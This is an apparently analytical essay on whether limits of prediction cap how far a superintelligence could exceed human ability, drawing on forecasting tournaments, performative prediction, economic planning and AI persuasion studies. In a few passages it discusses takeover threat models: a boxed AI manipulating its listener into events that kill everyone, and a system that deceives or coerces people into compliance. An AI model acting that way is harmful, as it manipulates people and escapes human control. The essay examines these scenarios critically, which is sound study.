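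AI systems have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the best language model in October 2025 scored 0.101 on the ForecastBench test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the gap was too small to measure reliably. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

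But these results do not yet prove that AI systems are better than the best human forecasters. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the best in the world. In direct comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Metaculus's team of professional forecasters outscored its team of the best AI systems in all four quarters, and the professionals still led individual systems in May 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

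Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Entrants can see this price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying it. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, nobody had reliably beaten it, not even the superforecasters. The price already combines what many traders know, so a forecaster who reads the same news has little to add.

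Accuracy also falls as the date of the event gets further away. Hindustan Times reports a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could at 60. In a chaotic system with a fixed error-growth rate, better measurement would add a fixed number of days. Here greater skill multiplied the time by five, but a single comparison can't show whether it would do so again. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts for two decades, found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and capable AI forecasters are too new to have been tested over several years.

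Choosing a policy requires a different sort of forecast, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer may mislead a planner. If cities cut police budgets mostly when crime is already falling, a forecaster could rightly predict low crime after a cut that did nothing to reduce it. Tournaments also can't score forecasts for policies that nobody adopts, so their records have the same gap as the dam operator's.

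### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast of people's behaviour may make it wrong, because people can respond to it. Voters read polls and drivers check traffic reports, whereas a storm does not react to the weather forecast.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a city forecasts that p thousand cars will use a bridge, and f(p) thousand then use it, where p and f(p) are both between 0 and 100. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p. At p = 0, f(p) cannot be below p, and at p = 100 it cannot be above p. If f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in traffic, f(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many forecasts at once.

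If people's response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. For example, if every driver uses the bridge when the forecast is below 50 and avoids it otherwise, any forecast the city publishes will be wrong. Real crowds rarely switch all at once, because people have different thresholds.

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find it. The city might try publishing yesterday's traffic as today's forecast. Suppose 60,000 drivers would cross an empty bridge, and every 1,000 cars in the forecast deter 500. Then, in thousands of cars, f(p) = 60 − 0.5p, and the correct forecast is 40. On another bridge, 100,000 would cross if it were empty, and every 1,000 cars in the forecast deter 1,500. Then f(p) = 100 − 1.5p, and the correct forecast is again 40.

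| Day | First bridge: forecast | First bridge: real traffic | Second bridge: forecast | Second bridge: real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 44 | 34 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 34 | 49 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 49 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 26.5 | 60.3 |
| 5 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 60.3 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 9.6 | 85.6 |

On the first bridge, the error halves each day and the forecasts approach 40. On the second, the error grows by half each day, although the first forecast was almost right. From day 7, the second bridge alternates between empty and full.

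In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of this process, which they called performative prediction. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the data it has helped to create converges if people's response is weak enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the penalty for error curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the slope of that penalty depends on the data and the model. For the bridges, with squared error as the penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Here ε is the response, so the condition holds for a response of 0.5 but not for 1.5.

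The failure on the second bridge comes from a naive method. After two days, the city could notice that lowering the forecast by 10 raised traffic by 15, work out how traffic depends on the forecast, and publish 40. It could also move each new forecast only halfway towards yesterday's traffic, which would take it from 44 to 39, 40.25 and then 39.9. With thousands of linked forecasts, finding a fixed point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

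More than one forecast may also be correct when the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose a respected forecaster announces that a bank has a 90% chance of failing. Depositors withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 90%. If the forecaster had announced 10%, the depositors would have stayed and the chance would have been 10%. Both forecasts are accurate and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank safer. Accuracy can even favour the worse outcome, because a forecast of 100% would have a perfect score if depositors responded by making failure certain.

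### The Lucas critique

Comparing policies has the same problem as forecasting. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists could not use patterns in past data to compare new policies, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

His best-known example was the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented figures, that unemployment is 5% minus half of unexpected inflation, and that people have expected 2% inflation for years. When inflation happened to be 4%, unemployment was 4%, and an economist who plots the data finds that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The government then holds inflation at 6%. In the first year unemployment falls to 3%, as the economist would have predicted from the data. Then people begin to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

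Collecting more data from the years of low inflation would not have revealed the mistake. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and know, and to derive their behaviour from that. A model that included expectations would have got this case right. But people's wants may also change, and a model of their reasoning can itself be wrong, so economists who know from Lucas's critique what a good model must include may still be unable to build one.

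### Does a powerful optimiser defeat itself?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies this line of thought to AI. It calls a system solipsistic if its developers train it as though the world does not react to it. Such a system learns from fixed data and passes fixed tests, but once it is deployed, people, institutions and other AI systems adjust to what it does. In one imagined example, booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables are empty.

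Optimisation is self-undermining if the changes that improve performance on past data make performance worse in use. Suppose a trading system finds a contract that has always risen by £10 after a certain signal. Based on past prices, buying θ contracts earns £10θ, so buying more always looks better. But other traders notice the buying, and the gain per contract falls by £1 for each one bought. The profit is therefore £θ(10 − θ), which peaks at £25 with five contracts. A system that relies on past data and buys 20 loses £200.

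Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a more intelligent system would predict the other traders' reactions and buy five. No records exist of a world that contains the new system. People may react to being predicted, so each prediction can change what has to be predicted next. And people's possible actions combine in far too many ways to model.

None of these reasons is decisive. The fixed-point results show that a forecast can allow for its own effects. A system can also keep its forecasts private, though not its actions. It can buy one contract, then two, to learn how the other traders respond. It doesn't need to model each trader separately, since the profit here depends only on their combined effect on the price. But the reaction reduces the profit even when the system knows about it, so the five contracts earn £25 instead of the £50 implied by past prices. Small trial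 purchases also give little warning if buying slightly more would cause a market panic.

The paper's mathematical result is also narrower than its thesis. It shows that optimisation undermines itself if other actors' responses harm the system and are strong enough. But some responses improve a system's results, as when people learn to use a helpful tool. Some of the real examples that Trivedi and colleagues cite also show harm to others rather than failure by the system's own standard. For instance, pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high hurt customers but do what their owners wanted. A study of automated electricity use is a closer match. In it, many devices could switch on together when power was cheap and then switch off together when the price jumped, much like the traffic on the second bridge.

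Their other argument would apply even to a system that could predict every reaction. They say that people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions, and that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they consider illegitimate. This limits what a system can achieve through willing cooperation. The argument is less convincing for a system that could deceive people or force them to comply, since unpopular governments have sometimes stayed in power for decades.

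The argument is therefore strongest against systems that stop learning after release. Trivedi and colleagues accept that such systems can do well in narrow tasks, and want developers to test new systems against opponents that adapt.

### Can a computer plan an economy?

Economists have argued about central planning for a century, and the dispute involves most of the limits in this section. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not plan rationally, because machines and raw materials would have no prices without markets for them, and planners could not tell whether a railway was worth the steel needed to build it.

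Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for each good, and factory managers would produce until the cost of one more unit equalled the price. The board would then raise the price if there was a shortage and lower it if goods piled up. This is feedback control, and the board would not need to know how any factory worked. But prices might never settle. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed simple economies in which prices that follow this rule circle around the right values forever. In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations directly in less than a second, and described the market as a pre-electronic calculating device.

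Friedrich Hayek had already argued in 1945 that a planner's main difficulty is getting the necessary knowledge, rather than calculating with it. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on this knowledge without having it themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. The prediction markets above are a small example, since even skilled forecasters struggle to predict better than the market price.

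### A thousand years, or eleven days

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how much computation it would take to plan an economy in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He assumed that planners would use linear programming, a method that finds the best combination of quantities when costs and limits are proportional to those quantities. The computing time grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to choose.

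The Soviet economy of the early 1980s had about 12 million different products. Shalizi noted that a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, which he rounded down to one second to be generous. But a winter coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different quantities. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long. The one second becomes roughly a thousand years.

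Present hardware changes that answer. A good desktop computer in 2012 performed about 10¹¹ operations per second, and a leading supercomputer now performs about 10¹⁸. If the work divides perfectly among the supercomputer's processors, Shalizi's thousand years shrink to less than an hour. If the smaller problem takes five minutes, rather than the one second he generously assumed, the full plan takes about eleven days. Supercomputers often reach only about 1% of their top speed on calculations of this kind, which would stretch the eleven days to three years.

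| Assumption | Time for 12 billion quantities |
|---|---|
| Shalizi's estimate, 2012 | About 1,000 years |
| Ten million times faster | 53 minutes |
| The same, with five minutes for the small problem | 11 days |
| The same, at 1% of that speed | 3 years |

These are rough figures, and n^3.5 may be too pessimistic. Most products need only a few others as inputs, which lets good software skip much of the work, and planners could also save time by accepting an approximate answer. But adding detail to the plan soon cancels any gain in speed. If the plan needs a separate quantity for each day of the year, the same formula multiplies the eleven days by about 900 million.

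Linear programming also leaves out much of a real economy. It assumes that making twice as many cars takes twice as much of everything, although a large factory is usually cheaper per car than a small one. Including such savings makes the problem much harder to solve in the worst case. Markets don't reach the exact optimum either, so a planner's approximate answer only has to be better than the market's to be useful.

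### What faster computers leave unsolved

The calculation depends on accurate numbers, and the people who know those numbers may have reasons to hide them. Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers learned to conceal how much they could produce.

Suppose a planner wants one machine part, worth £12, from each of many factories. Half of them can make it for £5 and half for £10, but only each factory's manager knows its cost. If the planner promises to pay whatever cost a manager reports, every manager will report at least £10. If it offers everyone £5, the high-cost factories won't produce, and the planner loses £2 of value on each part they don't make. If it offers everyone £10, it gets all the parts but pays the low-cost factories £5 more than they need. A faster algorithm wouldn't remove this trade-off, because the planner would still lack information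 that only the managers have.

Sensors and inspections could reveal some of these facts, and a superintelligence might infer a factory's costs from its electricity use. That would weaken Hayek's objection considerably for anything a machine can measure. But managers who knew what the sensors recorded could change their behaviour to produce the readings they wanted, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Markets have trouble with private information too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary arrangement can in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

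What consumers want is harder to measure than what factories can make, partly because people often don't know what they want until someone offers them a choice. Nobody in 1990 could have told a planner how much they would pay for a smartphone. Preferences also respond to the plan itself. If a city builds only roads, its residents will want cars, and a planner who surveys them will conclude that roads were the right choice. Trivedi and colleagues make the same point about video recommendation systems, which can shape the tastes they are supposed to serve. A planner can keep measuring what people want and adjusting the plan, as Lange's board would, but can't use people's current preferences as a neutral test of a plan that would change them.

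Finally, the computer needs an objective. Suppose one plan gives two regions incomes of 60 each, and another gives them 100 and 40. The second plan produces a higher total income but leaves the poorer region worse off than the first plan would. More computing power can help show what each plan would produce and how the choice between them depends on the weight given to the poorer region. It cannot determine what that weight should be, and the two regions may well disagree about it.

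## How much room do these limits leave above human ability?

A limit on prediction keeps a superintelligence close to the human level only where people are already near that limit. AI Impacts defines headroom as the gap between human performance at a task and the best possible performance, and uses three games to show how much it varies. Noughts and crosses has none, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, since the best computer has been stronger than the best human since 1997. AI Impacts argues that in pinball no player, however intelligent, can plan a shot that bounces off the disks more than a few times, so a superintelligence could beat a person only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the disks.

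That low ceiling applies to predicting the ball, not to scoring points, so the headroom depends on which task we measure.

### Why the advantage might be small

AI Impacts describes a story that people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with everyone dead. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because at some point the plan will depend on something chaotic. Even modest uncertainty at each step makes a long plan likely to fail. A plan that needs twenty events in a row, each with a 90% chance, succeeds only 12% of the time.

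*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) concludes that a superintelligence might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, because exponential gains in knowledge can bring only linear gains in foresight. The paper also reports a test of the chess program Stockfish on 100 mid-game positions. Once the program had examined about half a million possible positions, doubling the search changed its choice of move only about 5% of the time. But at the speed the paper reports, Stockfish examines that many positions in about half a second, which is probably enough time per move for it to beat any human. The program was therefore already above human level when the returns to extra search diminished.

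Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that intelligence matters less the further ahead someone has to plan. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy without trying it. They expect AI systems to become much better than people at engineering, but to have a far smaller advantage, if any, at running companies and countries. They therefore think a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with one run entirely by AI.

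Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, heads of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7, and mayors 0.6. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

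These scores may reflect how people enter each job. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, which is not how voters choose candidates. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, from 0.4 above average to 0.85, although larger companies presumably need longer plans. All these men are also within the human range, so we can learn little from their scores about a mind far outside it.

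AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman are partly right. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system still takes a lot of skill, but each increase in intelligence helps less than the last. Leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the Swedish scores. But AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Chess gives some reason for this doubt. Barak and Edelman mention that human-computer teams used to beat computers playing alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once the programs became so strong that the human added nothing. They count chess as a short-term task, so this example doesn't refute their view of long-term planning.

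In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in such tasks, because most of the remaining error is irreducible.

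Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes studying the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much an agent gains from a little more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a more intelligent agent may gain little if it lacks data or has to wait for an experiment. Particle physicists already have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also lists chaos, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics among the things that can limit an agent.

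### Are people already near the limits?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that people may not be close to them. Other critics of the argument from chaos add that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found most of the world's predictable patterns, which would also leave human science with little to discover.

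Poor human performance at a task does not prove that much better performance is impossible. Sotala cites James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers performed badly. Shanteau linked the difference partly to feedback. A weather forecaster repeats the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. A parole officer may wait years to find out whether a released prisoner commits another crime, and never finds out what the prisoners who stayed in prison would have done if released.

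Parole officers may therefore do badly because nobody can predict reoffending, or because they have had little chance to learn. A system that learned from every parole decision in a country would get more feedback. But in the Fragile Families Challenge, modern methods using data on thousands of families barely outperformed a simple model that used four pieces of information. So more feedback may improve predictions substantially in some professions and very little in others, and we can't tell which from the experts' record alone.

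A superintelligence can also beat human competitors without reaching the physical limits of prediction, because a small advantage can be enough. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives the example of a trading system that dominates the market because it predicts prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals. The paper also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games.

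Small advantages also add up over many contests. Suppose two companies compete for contracts, and one has a 52% chance of winning each. Its chance of winning most of them is about 55% if there are 11 contracts and about 90% if there are 1,001. This assumes that the contests are independent, and the advantage can't add up when a single contest decides everything.

An agent can also choose plans that need less prediction. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay commented that people would ask a helpful superintelligence for plans that don't require predicting the unpredictable, rather than for the predictions themselves. If the agent in the twenty-event plan above can check each step and retry it once if it fails, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the whole plan's from 12% to 82%, even though no forecast has improved. This works only if the agent can repeat a failed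 step without causing new problems.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI Impacts suggested in 2023 that the ceiling on persuasion might be fairly low, even for a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman were sceptical too, comparing the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how close skilled people are to that ceiling, in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

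In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI system about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

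| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised for about eight hours against the AI system that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the main analysis of the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders did as well as the AI average.

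In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results are evidence that even the best people are below the ceiling, at least in short text conversations with strangers. But they don't show that AI understood people better. The AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

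The limit also reduced the number of factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Among the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed people's opinions more. Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making false ones.

Most of AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to have come from speed and volume. At human speed, the best debaters may already be near the limit, although a system trained specifically to write short, slow messages might do better than those in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that other groups, such as experienced negotiators or politicians, might do better than the people they tested.

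When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. Someone who wanted to change opinions for years would probably have to keep returning to the same people, most of whom would not be paid to listen as study participants are.

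*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that evidence has refuted their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The persuasion experiments don't settle whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, because someone who changes their mind about a policy or gives a few pence to charity is not clearly doing so. In forecasting, AI systems have matched the best humans but have not yet clearly surpassed them.

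### From mathematics to medicine

AI has improved quickly in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a newer DeepMind system solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit.

These results show fast progress, but they don't measure how much room is left above human ability. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how far the best possible mathematician could go, because a test can't measure ability beyond its own limit.

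A program can check many mathematical answers quickly and practise on new problems without waiting for anything outside the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar advantage in games, where DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have also improved through practice, but over more than two decades, because developers had to make the cars safer before letting them practise in harder conditions.

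Tests on old data are no substitute for this kind of practice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A more intelligent designer might have noticed this mistake in the list of inputs, but would still have needed data from real hospitals to find out how well the tool worked.

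In biology, Amodei expects the returns to intelligence to be high despite slow experiments. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His reasons are that the same few people often make several of them, that many did not need much money, and that scientists could have made some of them years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

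These reasons give some support to the tenfold figure, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Researchers who have made one major discovery also attract money and good students more easily, which could help them make another. Part of the delay with CRISPR was due to missing evidence, because scientists did not confirm by experiment that it protects bacteria against viruses until 2007. A superintelligence might have suggested that experiment much sooner, but it could not have known the result for certain without running it.

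### What a faster or larger workforce could do

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even if no copy could predict anything better than a human expert, together they could take more measurements, run more experiments and correct mistakes sooner. How much this helps depends on how long they have to wait for the results of their actions.

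Suppose a drug project needs four years of thinking and planning, and six years of experiments that have to follow one another. If an agent thinks k times as fast as people and needs n experiments that each take τ years, the project takes

4/k + nτ years.

An agent that thinks 100 times as fast finishes in just over six years instead of ten. A further 100-fold speedup saves only about two more weeks. If the agent also chooses its experiments well enough to need only half as many, it finishes in about three years. Once thinking is fast enough, the agent gains more from choosing better experiments than from thinking even faster.

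A larger workforce can also run experiments at the same time. Suppose metalworkers want to find the smallest amount of an additive that stops a steel from rusting, and each test takes a month. Running one test at a time, they can halve the range of possible amounts each month, while running nine at once lets them cut it to a tenth.

| Tests at the same time | Time needed | Total number of tests |
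|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 20 |
| 9 | 6 months | 54 |
| 99 | 3 months | 297 |
| 999 | 2 months | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 month | 999,999 |

The first eight extra tests each month save 14 months. Saving the last possible month takes almost a million tests, and no number of laboratories can reduce the time below one month. The agent also needs steel, equipment and permission to use them, which it can't get just by making more copies of itself.

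Averaging 100 independent readings reduces random error by a factor of ten, but if errors in a system double every day, that extends a forecast by only 3.3 days. An agent that can intervene gains much more from measuring often. If it measures the same system to within one millimetre and corrects any deviation it sees, the deviation can reach 128 millimetres between weekly corrections but only 2 millimetres between daily ones. Matching the daily result with weekly corrections would require measurements 64 times as precise.

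Another reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined ten trillion simulated people, all unusually able, working together at 100 times human speed and controlling robots around the world. The reader wrote that they would not be omniscient but would show that there is ample headroom above humans. Such a group could far exceed present human abilities without breaking any limit on prediction. However, copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake, so agreement on a forecast among a million copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a million independent experts.

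Speed can also help an agent's opponents. Another comment on the essay points out that less intelligent controllers can undo an agent's plan if they measure and correct more often than it does. People can also slow a contest down. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that regulators introduced new limits after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. These limits included circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far.

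Amodei expects an intelligent agent to find ways around many obstacles over time, perhaps by developing tests on cells that replace slower experiments on live animals. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident that a particular obstacle can't be avoided.

But a faster test is useful only if it predicts the result that matters. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a sign of higher risk. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A superintelligence might find a better early sign, but it would need survival data from real patients to check it, and it would have to wait for those data unless they already existed.

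Experiments on whole societies are harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on drugs or economic policy, because mistakes would harm the people affected. A country can have only one central-bank interest rate at a time, and a change may take more than a year to have its full effect. A million copies of an economist could analyse the result in seconds, but they would still have to wait for that effect to appear.
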